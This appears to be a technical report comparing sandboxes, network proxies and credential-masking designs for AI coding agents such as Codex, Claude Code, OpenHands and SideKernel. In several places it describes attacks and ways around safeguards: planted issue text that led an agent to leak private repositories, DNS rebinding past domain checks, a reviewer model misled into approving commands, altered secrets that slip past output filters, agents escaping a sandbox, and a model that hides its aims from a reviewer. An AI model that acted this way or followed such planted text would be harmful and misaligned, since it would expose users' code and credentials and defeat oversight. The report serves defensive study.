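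Codex blocks the action if the reviewer fails to start, times out or gives an answer that Codex can't interpret. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe. If the reviewer refuses the action, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route, and to find a safer method or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, which the reviewer checks again and may still refuse.

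Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions. The 99% approval rate measures convenience rather than safety, since a reviewer that approved nearly everything could have an equally high rate.

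The safety evidence comes from test cases that OpenAI built. The reviewer refused 90.3% of cases in which an agent went too far on its own initiative, for example by transferring data or weakening security. It refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running an outsider's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Adding cases of deletion and data tampering lowered the second figure to 90.2%, though the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the cases it let through were not serious enough to block. Anthropic's paid testers let most dangerous commands through. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a gap this wide suggests that the reviewer model is a better check than a tired user.

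The reviewer is still a model reading text, some of which may come from an attacker. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect any system of this kind to give firm guarantees, and they warn against relying on the reviewer to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

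### Domain rules and development containers

Two settings control network access for local commands. Setting `network_access` to `true` gives commands an unrestricted connection. Turning on `network_proxy` as well sends their traffic through a proxy that applies the developer's list of allowed and denied domains. The proxy setting has no effect while network access is off. If a developer turns on network access and writes domain rules but forgets to turn on the proxy, Codex doesn't enforce the rules and the connection stays unrestricted.

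With the proxy on, Codex allows no outside destination until the developer adds one, and a denial always overrides a permission. It also blocks private addresses, such as those of a company's internal services, even when an approved name leads to one. OpenAI acknowledges that someone who controls a domain can get around this check by pointing the domain at a public address while Codex checks it and at a private one moments later, a trick called DNS rebinding. Codex reduces this risk but can't eliminate it without holding the whole connection to the address it checked. Where hostile domains are a realistic concern, OpenAI recommends additional controls at a lower level of the network.

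Web search works separately, and by default the agent searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes the agent less likely to encounter recently planted text, though OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. With full access, search switches to live pages by default, so the agent reads riskier material when it has the fewest limits.

Some developers run Codex inside a development container, which packages a project's tools into a shared setup for the team. Codex's own Linux sandbox may not work there, because the container can block the system features it needs. In that case, OpenAI lets developers turn off the inner sandbox and rely on the container. But a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login, so OpenAI recommends this only for trusted repositories. OpenAI supplies an example container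 with a firewall, which it describes as a starting point. If a team depends on the firewall for isolation, it needs extra protection against DNS rebinding.

### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes the company's own settings. Administrators permit only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes, so employees can't choose full access. Auto-review handles requests to leave the sandbox, and web search uses only the stored index. The network proxy allows expected domains, blocks known bad ones and requires approval for the rest. The published example allows OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page, and blocks a site where anyone can post text.

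Codex stores its login and MCP server credentials in the operating system's protected key store instead of a plain file. Employees must sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which records their Codex activity.

Some settings in the example are looser than the defaults. The agent can write to the whole `~/development` folder, so a mistake in one project could damage another. It can also connect to services on the employee's machine, which Codex normally blocks. Rules let certain commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including ones that view pull requests and inspect Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. These commands only read data, but their output enters the model context and may include sensitive data. These choices are understandable for a company whose developers use all of this daily, and blocking full access probably matters more than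 any of them.

OpenAI also logs more of its own Codex use than the default settings would. By default, Codex exports no logs, and it leaves out the user's prompts when someone turns exporting on. OpenAI records the prompts along with approvals, tool results and network decisions. When security software flags something odd on an employee's machine, an AI system reads these records to determine what the user asked for and what the agent did, then passes its analysis to the security team. This can reveal a harmful action that the sandbox and the reviewer allowed, but only after it has happened. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmful actions the arrangement has stopped or found.

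### Permission profiles and other recent changes

OpenAI is replacing the older sandbox modes with permission profiles, which are still in beta. A profile combines file and network rules under one name. The three built-in profiles, `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, correspond to the old modes, and developers can write their own. The main improvement is control over what the agent can read. A profile can hide the SSH folder or all files with names ending in `.env`, which often contain passwords, while the agent works normally on the rest of the project. It can also limit reading to the project and the system files that common tools need.

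Codex doesn't combine the old and new settings, which is a risk for developers who switch gradually. According to OpenAI, if `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex generally uses the old settings and ignores the default profile. A forgotten line could therefore leave keys readable that the developer believes are hidden. Rules that match file names can also miss files, because on Linux and Windows Codex may search for matches before the sandbox starts, and a developer can limit how many folder levels it searches.

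Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists several related changes from November 2026. Version 0.167.0 came with documentation for command rules that require fresh human approval. Since version 0.169.0, automated runs ignore a project's own configuration and MCP servers until the user trusts the folder, even if the run has permission to write there. Version 0.170.0 fixed a bug that made some sessions lose their sandbox restrictions when permissions changed or when one session started another.

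MCP servers are one of the main exceptions to the sandbox's limits, but *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of running one inside the sandbox, where the same limits would apply. OpenAI is also working on masking credentials in Codex, according to commit messages from October republished by Navigara. Where masking isn't available, such as in an unsupported shell, Codex would show a warning and run the command with the real credentials.

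## SideKernel: stronger isolation in a virtual machine, and why many users run no sandbox

On a developer's Mac or Linux machine, the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex rely on the machine's own kernel to enforce their rules. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a sandbox for Macs that gives the agent a second kernel inside a small virtual machine. Prasakis built it as a practicum project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, after surveying agent users about what makes sandboxes hard to use. Fewer than 40% of the respondents were using a sandbox.

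### What a second kernel adds

Programs inside an operating-system sandbox or a container still send their requests, known as system calls, to the same kernel that runs everything else on the computer. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single flaw in that kernel is enough for code to escape a container.

A microVM is a virtual machine with only the few parts that a job needs. An agent that takes over the microVM's kernel still has to break through the virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that provides the virtual hardware. Leaving out unneeded virtual devices gives the agent less code to attack. Schneier (2026) warns in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, with features such as a display, won't contain an agent skilled at hacking.

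gVisor comes between containers and microVMs because it handles a container's system calls itself, which exposes less of the host's kernel. It's harder to rank containers against operating-system sandboxes. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because it shares the host's kernel but also has that kernel enforce a strict policy.

### What stronger isolation costs

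Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, list typical start-up times for each kind of isolation.

| Isolation, roughly from weakest to strongest | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (bubblewrap) | about 30 ms |
| Container (Docker) | about 300 ms |
| gVisor | about 200 ms |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | about 100 ms |

Sandlock is Wang and Zheng's own operating-system sandbox, which starts in about 6 ms. They benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are rough guides. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) gives a somewhat higher boot time for Firecracker, in the low hundreds of milliseconds. On either figure, a microVM starts about as fast as a container, despite its stronger boundary. The delay would matter if a new sandbox started for every command, since an agent may run dozens of commands a minute, but a developer who opens one microVM for a whole session would barely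 notice it.

Preparing the software inside the sandbox can take far longer. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three large Python libraries not yet on the machine. It was ready after 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the libraries. When they restored a saved sandbox with one of the libraries already loaded, it was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

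gVisor also slows programs while they run. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare agents, reports an extra 2 to 5 ms for each new network connection and 20% to 40% more time for reading files in sequence. Neither mattered much there, because each call to the model took between half a second and three seconds. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads many more files, so the slowdown would probably be more noticeable.

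Anthropic found other problems when it put Claude Cowork in a full virtual machine. At first the whole agent ran inside, so the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside, leaving only code execution inside. Business customers also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. They can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

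### What SideKernel shares with the Mac

SideKernel uses Apple's virtualization software to run a small Linux system in a virtual machine. Prasakis assumes the agent is hostile, whether because of planted text or its own error, and has full control inside the virtual machine. The protection therefore depends on what SideKernel lets through the virtual machine's boundary.

When the developer types `sidekernel` in a project's folder, a new virtual machine starts with that folder inside it. The agent can't reach the Mac's other files, but it can request one with the `sk-drop` command, and the developer approves the request in a window on the Mac. This isolation protects SSH keys much better than Claude Code's default settings, which let a sandboxed command read them.

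The agent can read, change or delete anything in the project's folder, and its changes apply to the real files. Prasakis accepts this risk because an agent running directly on the Mac has the same access. But Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only and Claude Code protects parts of it, because git can run programs from there. In SideKernel, a misled agent could change those programs, and they would run on the Mac the next time the developer used git. The second kernel doesn't prevent this because the programs would run outside the virtual machine.

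SideKernel's network control is a single switch. Turning it on blocks every outside address except Anthropic's, and turning it off requires the developer's approval. The switch cannot allow a package registry and block the rest, so a developer who needs to install packages has to leave the whole network open. A misled agent could then send the project's code anywhere. SideKernel also automatically makes any network port that opens in the virtual machine available on the Mac. This lets a developer view a test website in the usual browser, but Prasakis notes that a malicious agent could use it to expose a harmful service.

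SideKernel reads the developer's Claude login from the Keychain, the Mac's protected store for passwords, after the developer enters a password to permit it. A proxy on the Mac then adds the login to the agent's requests, so the login stays out of the virtual machine unless the developer first signs in from inside the sandbox. In that case, SideKernel moves the login to the Keychain and deletes the copy in the sandbox. SideKernel does not yet protect other credentials this way, such as GitHub tokens or database passwords.

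Each virtual machine is temporary, but the `save` command keeps installed packages and settings for later sessions, including sessions on other projects. Prasakis lists no risk for this feature. But the command runs inside the virtual machine, so a misled agent could presumably run it and carry a malicious package into the developer's next project.

SideKernel supports only Claude Code and keeps no logs, and nobody has formally reviewed its security. The agent works in Linux, so it can't test native Mac applications.

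### Who runs a sandbox, and why others don't

Prasakis recruited 80 people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's course forum and Slack channels. The 68 who used coding agents answered the rest of the survey. Of these, 23 worked in cybersecurity, 14 were software developers and 10 were platform engineers. The rest included managers, students and hobbyists. Claude Code was the most common agent, with 59 users.

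Twenty-six of the 68 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 (10.3%) had stopped and 35 (51.5%) had never used one. Those 35 could choose more than one reason for not having used one.

| Reason for never using a sandbox | People (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Didn't know of any good options | 11 |
| The security benefit didn't seem worth the effort | 9 |
| The agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient | 7 |
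| Had looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

The 33 current and former users reported mostly practical problems. Eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, eight had trouble with ports and networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Five found installation too hard, and five found it confusing to manage several sandboxes. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow, which fits the short start-up times. Nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulties, while six of the seven former users said the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

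These figures weakly support the claim that most users run no sandbox. Prasakis calls the results anecdotal and expects real use to be well below 38.2%, because people who work in security are more likely to run a sandbox. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

A bigger problem is that the question used the term "isolation environment", and seven people who said they had never used one also said that their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. If all seven had it turned on, 33 of the 68 (just under half) had some kind of sandbox. Some of the 26 Codex users may also have had one without realizing it, since Codex turns its sandbox on by default. Others may have wrongly believed they were protected, since Claude Code's is off by default. The survey still suggests that most people in this group hadn't set up a separate sandbox.

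Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 agent users, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid research panel. Of these, 53% restricted what their agents could access, but the restrictions could be anything from a few permission rules to a sandbox, so we can't tell from this figure how many used a sandbox. The survey also found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, so many people neither firmly limit what their agents can do nor carefully check their actions.

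### How SideKernel compares with other products

Prasakis chose products that run on a Mac, use a microVM and let the developer work with an agent in a terminal. Five products besides SideKernel qualified, but one, VibeBox, wouldn't run. Prasakis then checked the remaining products for 23 features related to the problems users had reported. A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task, however awkward.

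| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis designed SideKernel around these problems, wrote the tests and did the scoring, so SideKernel was likely to score well. Prasakis acknowledges the bias and tried to limit it by fixing the pass criteria in advance. The scoring wasn't harsh on competitors. In one test, three of them passed by copying in a file with a command run on the Mac, although the written definition ruled out such commands.

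The equal totals don't reflect an important difference in security, because every test counts equally and pasting an image adds as much to the score as a network allowlist. SideKernel is the only product that passed the two clipboard tests and the one for reusing an existing Claude login. Unlike all its competitors, it can't limit the agent to approved addresses. Docker Sandboxes is the only product that lists the domains the agent has contacted and stores credentials other than the agent's own. On this evidence, it is the better product for a developer worried about leaks, though its code isn't open to inspection.

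None of the tests measures whether a sandbox can contain a hostile agent or how quickly a new user can set it up. Prasakis also left out sandboxes based on Seatbelt, including those built into Claude Code and Codex. The comparison therefore can't show whether a microVM is now as easy to use as the sandbox many developers already have.

### Isolation in open-source agents

Many developers will use whatever isolation their agent comes with, and that isolation varies widely. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. It excludes Claude Code, whose source code isn't public.

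Five agents (SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover and Prometheus) run their commands in Docker containers. Rombaut classes all five as built mainly for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs automatically. Of the five built for interactive use, only Codex uses operating-system restrictions. OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Aider run commands directly on the developer's machine. The first two have the most GitHub stars of any agents in the study. Prasakis lists a sandbox that Google provides for Gemini CLI, so Rombaut is probably describing its default setup. Rombaut found no agent that used gVisor or a microVM.

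The interactive agents rely on other safeguards. Gemini CLI and OpenCode have rules about which actions need approval, and Aider depends on the user to choose the files and review the changes. Cline lets users set approvals for each tool. It also records the project's files in a hidden git repository after every action so that the user can undo mistaken changes, but this doesn't help if the agent has sent out a password.

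Prasakis's survey suggests a reason for the split between the two groups. A benchmark agent needs little beyond a fresh copy of a repository, while a developer's agent needs the local tools, logins and running services that people found hard to recreate in a sandbox. Rombaut studied fixed versions of the code from early 2026, so some of these agents may have added isolation since.

### Whether a weaker sandbox that people use protects more

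SideKernel focuses on convenience because a sandbox protects only the people who run it. The same reasoning can count against a virtual machine if developers are more willing to use a simpler sandbox that shares the host's kernel. Most threats to a coding agent's user don't involve a kernel flaw. A misled agent can read a key with an ordinary file request and send it over an ordinary connection, and a well-configured operating-system sandbox can block both. A microVM adds protection against kernel exploits, which take far more skill. For most developers, adopting a basic sandbox therefore matters more than upgrading from one to a microVM.

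The survey supports this up to a point. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 hadn't considered it and only 4 had found it too difficult. A more convenient sandbox won't reach people who aren't looking for one, but a sandbox that is on by default will. Warning people about the danger may not help much either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how much people used agents. Convenience seems to matter more for keeping users, since nearly all of those who had stopped using a sandbox said the effort wasn't worth it.

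But people may take more risks once they have a sandbox. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Three of the interviewees said they paid less attention there. This is reasonable if the sandbox works, and it reduces approval fatigue, but it's dangerous if the developer wrongly believes the sandbox hides passwords. The study didn't measure how often this leads to harm.

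SideKernel puts a stronger boundary between the agent and the Mac than Claude Code's sandbox does. But with its network open, SideKernel does less to stop an agent from leaking the project's code than Claude Code's sandbox does with a short allowlist. Everyday leaks depend more on which files and addresses the user lets the agent reach than on the kind of kernel.

A separate kernel matters more when an agent runs unsupervised or may try to escape its sandbox. Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They escaped their sandbox by chaining several flaws together. Wang and Zheng have good reason to favor a lightweight sandbox, but they still recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many customers on shared machines.

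People also don't necessarily avoid strong isolation. Among the 26 current sandbox users in Prasakis's survey, 12 used Docker Sandboxes and 9 used a full virtual machine, while 7 used Nono, which relies on the operating system. Anthropic gave Claude Cowork a virtual machine because it didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. The virtual machine comes with the product, so those users don't have to install or configure it. Developers have to trade strength against convenience mainly when they set up the sandbox themselves.

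## Hiding credentials from the model: OpenHands and Claude Code compared

An agent running in a virtual machine still needs a token to open a pull request on GitHub, and the simplest way to provide one is to put it in the same virtual machine. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and Claude Code can both let an agent use a token without showing it to the model. OpenHands gives the real token to the command that needs it, while Claude Code gives the command a placeholder, but neither method changes what the token permits.

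### Secrecy and authority

Keeping a credential's value secret and limiting what an agent can do with it are separate aims. They are easy to confuse because most credentials are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent with such a token can both use it and reveal it. Hiding the value stops the agent from revealing the token but not from using it.

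*SUDP* (Yu, Geng et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways an attacker can succeed. In extraction, the attacker obtains the secret, or something derived from it that the service also accepts, and can use it repeatedly. In misuse, the attacker makes the service perform an operation the user never authorized, without necessarily learning the secret. If planted instructions lead an agent to delete a branch, the attacker has misused the agent's token, even if the token never left the machine.

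Hiding secrets from the model still matters because copies of a secret spread. According to AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents*, an agent with shell access can fetch a secret from the company's secret store as plain text. The value then enters the model context and can pass into the conversation history, logs and later tool calls. AWS's remedy depends on the model following instructions to refer to secrets by name. In OpenHands and Claude Code, the runtime hides the value instead.

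### OpenHands' secret registry

OpenHands' toolkit for building coding agents stores credentials in a component called the secret registry, described in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026). A developer registers a name and a value, such as `GITHUB_TOKEN` and the token itself. When the model requests a shell command, the runtime searches the command's text for registered names and exports the matching secrets as environment variables, so the command runs with the real values. The runtime then replaces every copy of those values in the output with the fixed text `<secret-hidden>`, which is all the model should see.

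OpenHands' *Secret Registry*, a guide for developers, includes a short program in which the user tells the agent to print a secret. The shell prints it, but the runtime masks the secret before the output reaches the model.

Instead of a fixed value, a developer can register a function that fetches the secret when a command needs it, for example from a company's secret store or a service that issues short-lived tokens. The developer can also replace a secret during a conversation without restarting the agent. Each conversation has its own registry, and the runtime removes secret values when it saves the conversation to disk.

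The registry does more to keep the token out of the model's context than to prevent its theft. The running command has the real value in an environment variable, and so does every program the command starts. A malicious package among those programs can read the variable and send it out over any connection it can open. OpenHands' first version ran all tool calls in Docker containers, but Wang and colleagues made sandboxing optional in the new toolkit, partly because MCP servers expect direct access to files and credentials. By default, the agent and its tools run on the developer's machine, and the registry doesn't restrict which addresses a command can contact.

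The runtime supplies only the secrets that a command names, so a routine test run normally gets none. This is an improvement on a token that stays in the environment for the whole session. But Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the runtime removes the variable afterwards, and an exported variable normally lasts until the shell session ends. OpenHands' own app may be less selective, since OpenHands explains in its settings guide that the app automatically exports saved secrets to the agent's runtime environment.

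The output mask works well when a command prints a token by accident, for example in an error message. It is less reliable when planted instructions lead the agent to look for the token, because the runtime has to detect the value in the output. In *Agent was able to print Runtime secret*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a staff member confirmed that Cursor's cloud agents also filter output by matching the secret's text, and that an altered secret gets past the filter. OpenHands' mask presumably has the same weakness.

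Aikido (2026) reports that versions 1.1.0 to 1.22.0 of the OpenHands toolkit wrote the keys for model providers into environment variables that the whole process shared. On a server running several customers' conversations in one process, one conversation could read another's key or use it by mistake. The separate registries didn't prevent this because the keys never went through them. Version 1.22.1 fixed the flaw.

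### Claude Code's placeholders

Claude Code's masking uses the sandbox and its network proxy. The developer lists an environment variable or a file under `sandbox.credentials` and sets its mode to `mask`. In each session, Claude Code creates a placeholder and gives it to sandboxed commands in place of the real value. A program such as GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, then puts the placeholder in its request as if it were a token. If the destination is permitted, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value and forwards the request.

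The sandbox's list of allowed domains determines where commands can connect, and a second list, `injectHosts`, determines which of those hosts may receive a particular credential. In one of Anthropic's examples, the proxy inserts a GitHub token only in requests to `api.github.com`. If the developer leaves out `injectHosts`, the proxy will, for most entries, insert the real value in requests to every allowed domain. A developer who has allowed GitHub, a package registry and an error-tracking service would then be trusting all three with the GitHub token.

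Many credential files also contain ordinary settings that programs need to read. The developer can write a pattern that matches only the secret, so that `gh`, for example, can still read the other settings in the file that holds its token. A pattern can also mask only the password in a database address.

Simple replacement doesn't work with AWS because its clients use the secret key to sign requests rather than sending it, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid. If the developer masks both the secret key and its key ID, Claude Code's proxy recognizes the placeholder ID and signs the request again with the real keys. It can't do this for some requests, including streaming uploads and links signed in advance, and by default those requests fail.

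Other products use proxies in a similar way. Docker's sandboxes have a proxy that authenticates the agent's requests with stored secrets. The user can share these secrets across all sandboxes or limit them to one.

### One GitHub token in both systems

Suppose an agent on a Linux machine has finished a fix and needs a GitHub token to open a pull request. In OpenHands, the developer has registered the token as `GITHUB_TOKEN`. In Claude Code, the developer has masked an environment variable of the same name and permitted `api.github.com`.

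| Step | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The secret registry holds the real token | The environment in which Claude Code started holds the real token |
| The model writes the command | The model knows the token's name | The model knows the token's name |
| The command runs | The command and every program it starts hold the real token | The command and every program it starts hold a placeholder |
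| The request leaves the machine | The command sends the real token | The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token |
| GitHub checks the request | GitHub receives the real token | GitHub receives the real token |
| The command prints the token | The runtime replaces it with `<secret-hidden>` | The output contains the placeholder |

The difference matters most if the command also runs code from a malicious package. With OpenHands, the package can copy a working token, which the package's author can then use from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it. With Claude Code, the package can copy only the placeholder, which GitHub would reject. But while the command runs, the package can make its own requests to `api.github.com`, and the proxy will presumably authenticate those as well.

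Codex cloud deletes secrets before the agent starts, and GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps them out of the agent's container, so neither leaves a real token where the agent's commands can copy it.

Claude Code's stricter method also takes more work to set up. If the proxy inserts a token only for `api.github.com`, the developer can use it to open the pull request but not to upload the branch, because Git uploads to `github.com`. The developer would have to permit `github.com` too.

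### When Claude Code's masking fails

Masking depends on several settings, and Anthropic documents what happens when one of them is missing or wrong.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The proxy doesn't decrypt traffic | The service receives the placeholder and refuses the login |
| The developer hasn't listed the credential | Sandboxed commands can read the real value |
| The credential is in a file on a Mac | Sandboxed commands can't read the file, so tools that need it don't work |
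| The pattern for the secret part of a file matches nothing, on Linux | By default, sandboxed commands can read the real file |
| The entry names a whole folder, or a file larger than 8 MiB | Claude Code blocks access instead of masking |
| The entry is in a repository's own settings | Claude Code ignores it |

Most of these failures are safe because the tool stops working and the developer notices. An unlisted credential is more dangerous because everything works normally while the real token is exposed. A pattern that matches nothing is just as easy to miss. If an update to `gh` renamed the field that holds its token, an old pattern would no longer find it, and commands could read the whole file. Anthropic chose to leave the file readable by default to allow for credentials that may not be there. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` blocks the file instead.

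The proxy has to decrypt traffic to find and replace placeholders. The setting for this, `tlsTerminate`, is off by default and still experimental. The proxy presents its own certificate to the program in the sandbox, reads the request, and opens a separate encrypted connection to the service. It doesn't use this access to check what the program is sending.

Claude Code ignores masking entries in a repository's settings because each entry permits the proxy to send a real credential to a server. If it honored them, someone could publish a repository whose settings sent a visitor's token to a server of their choice. For a credential that no command needs, the developer can use `deny` mode, which hides it completely. Any settings file can add a `deny` entry, and no other file can remove it.

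On a Mac, `gh` and other programs written in Go may be unable to verify certificates inside the sandbox. One fix Anthropic suggests is to run them outside the sandbox with their stored credentials. A developer who does this for `gh` loses masking for the program most likely to need a GitHub token.

Claude Code's file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox, so it can open a masked file and put the real token in the model's context. A permission rule against reading the file would prevent this, but it might also stop sandboxed commands from reading the placeholder copy.

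Other products have the same gap. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) proposes a rule that no tool, even one that only reads files, should be able to reach the places where login keys are normally stored. Joshi's own agent software, Crewroom, doesn't meet it. Joshi also explains why developers don't hide everything that might contain a secret. A project's tests may need its file of passwords, and if git can't read its own settings file, every git command fails. A list of hidden files can also miss backup copies with slightly different names.

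### The September 2026 vault experiment

A vault stores credentials in a separate service and adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent's code doesn't even need a placeholder. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested one called Corvic Security Vault on September 27, 2026. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault.

In this product, each outside service has a connector, a record that holds the service's address and credential. The agent's code chooses a connector by name, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that address. The researchers ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected outcome of each probe in advance.

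All 16 security probes had the expected outcome. In the GitHub experiment, a request for the user's account details succeeded even though the code supplied no token. The researchers then looked for the credential in places where a misled agent might look. They didn't find it in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, and the 12 common credential files they checked for didn't exist. Three echo services, which return whatever they receive, showed no sign of a token. A request to OpenAI's service failed for lack of a login, so the vault hadn't sent the GitHub token there. The sandbox also couldn't reach the addresses from which programs on Google's and Amazon's clouds normally obtain credentials.

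The FRED connector didn't work because it was set up to put the key in a request header, while FRED expects it in the web address. The researchers counted this as a functional failure and left it out of the security score. It still weakens the FRED experiment, because a vault that never sent the key anywhere would also pass a test for leaks. The GitHub experiment is stronger evidence, since the token did reach GitHub and the researchers didn't find it anywhere else they looked.

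Sixteen probes by the vendor's own staff can show that the product works as designed in an ordinary case, but not that it withstands an attacker. They didn't test redirects, DNS rebinding or a permitted service that someone had taken over. They also didn't test whether a misled agent could do harm through a connector that worked correctly.

They did estimate how much the vault reduces each threat. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the highest possible score is 25.

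| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A credential reaches the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Planted text misleads the agent | 25 | 12 |
| A connector has more permission than it needs | 20 | 15 |

These numbers are judgments rather than measurements, but the pattern makes sense. The vault helps most when the danger is that someone learns the token, and least when the token permits too much. Kenney and colleagues, writing about their own company's product, conclude that a vault is necessary but not sufficient.

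### Where a healthcare company's agents kept their credentials

A registry, placeholder or vault protects only the credentials that someone has put in it. *Caging the Agents*, the study of healthcare agents that measured gVisor's slowdown, also reports an audit of where credentials were kept. On March 11, 2026, the company, whose customers include hospital networks, checked the nine machines that ran its agents. The agents were general-purpose, but some used GitHub and all could run shell commands.

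One machine's shell start-up file contained 12 credentials, including a GitHub token and keys for the Amazon service that ran the agents' model. On that machine and one other, every user and program could read the configuration file in which the agent stored its credentials. A third machine had another Amazon key in its start-up file. The audit rated these four findings as high severity. It also found credentials scattered through project folders on two machines, and rated this as medium severity. Those credentials were still there when the study came out. The other six machines had no serious findings.

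The company fixed the four high-severity problems the same day by removing the keys from the start-up files and restricting access to the configuration files. However, it saved backups of the start-up files, which still contain the keys if they are unedited copies. *Caging the Agents* doesn't list replacing the keys among the fixes, though doing so would be safer because any program on the machine could have read them.

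The study covered nine machines at one company, so it can't show how common this is, and its only author is an executive there. But it found ordinary mistakes that masking can easily miss. Someone put a key in a start-up file to make a tool work, and it stayed there. A developer who masked only the one token they remembered would have left the other 11 readable.

The audit tool was an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines, so anyone who took it over could have reached every credential it was checking. The study proposes moving the keys to a proxy in a separate container beside each agent, which would add them to requests much as Claude Code's proxy does. The audit shows why the company wanted the proxy, but the company was still moving to that design, so there is no evidence from the audit of how well it works.

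Larger surveys suggest that loosely stored credentials are common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard system for issuing limited tokens. Another survey found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of them still valid. Yu and colleagues cite an audit in which 520 of 17,022 add-on skills for agents leaked credentials.

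Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using AI agents on those machines to search for them. Masking could have reduced the losses for tools running inside a sandbox, but a package installed in an ordinary terminal can read the real credential files.

### Misuse through a permitted service

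A model can still do harm with a token it cannot see, because Claude Code's proxy checks only a request's destination. It adds the token to any request to an approved host, whether the request reads a file, opens a pull request or deletes a repository. OpenHands' runtime doesn't check how the token is used either, and supplies it to any command that names it.

Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which an agent used GitHub through an MCP server. An attacker planted instructions in an issue on a public repository. The agent read the issue, followed the instructions and copied material from the user's private repositories into a public pull request. The attacker never needed to see the token. A proxy that checked only the destination would have allowed every request, because the agent was supposed to use GitHub.

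The harm was possible because one token covered every repository the user could reach. A token limited to the public repository would have let the agent work on the issue but not read the private code. The agent would still have followed the planted instructions, but it would have had nothing private to publish.

Mistakes follow the same pattern. For example, an agent at the company PocketOS used a token for the hosting service Railway to delete a database, and the problem was the token's permissions.

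Yu and colleagues compare 11 designs, including a proxy that Anthropic describes for agents that developers build with its toolkit. In their assessment, the proxy can keep secrets from a compromised agent only with help from other parts of the set-up, and it doesn't tie the user's permission to a particular operation. They found that the other secret managers and proxies they examined don't tie permission to an operation either. These products are designed to protect the value of a credential and leave decisions about its use to something else.

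### What narrow scope and short life add

The most direct way to limit authority is to issue a token with fewer permissions. The token for the pull request in the earlier example needs access to only one repository, without permission to delete it or change its settings. If the agent also has to look things up elsewhere, Kenney and colleagues recommend a separate read-only credential. The service enforces these limits, so they hold even if planted text misleads the agent, the sandbox fails or a thief copies the token.

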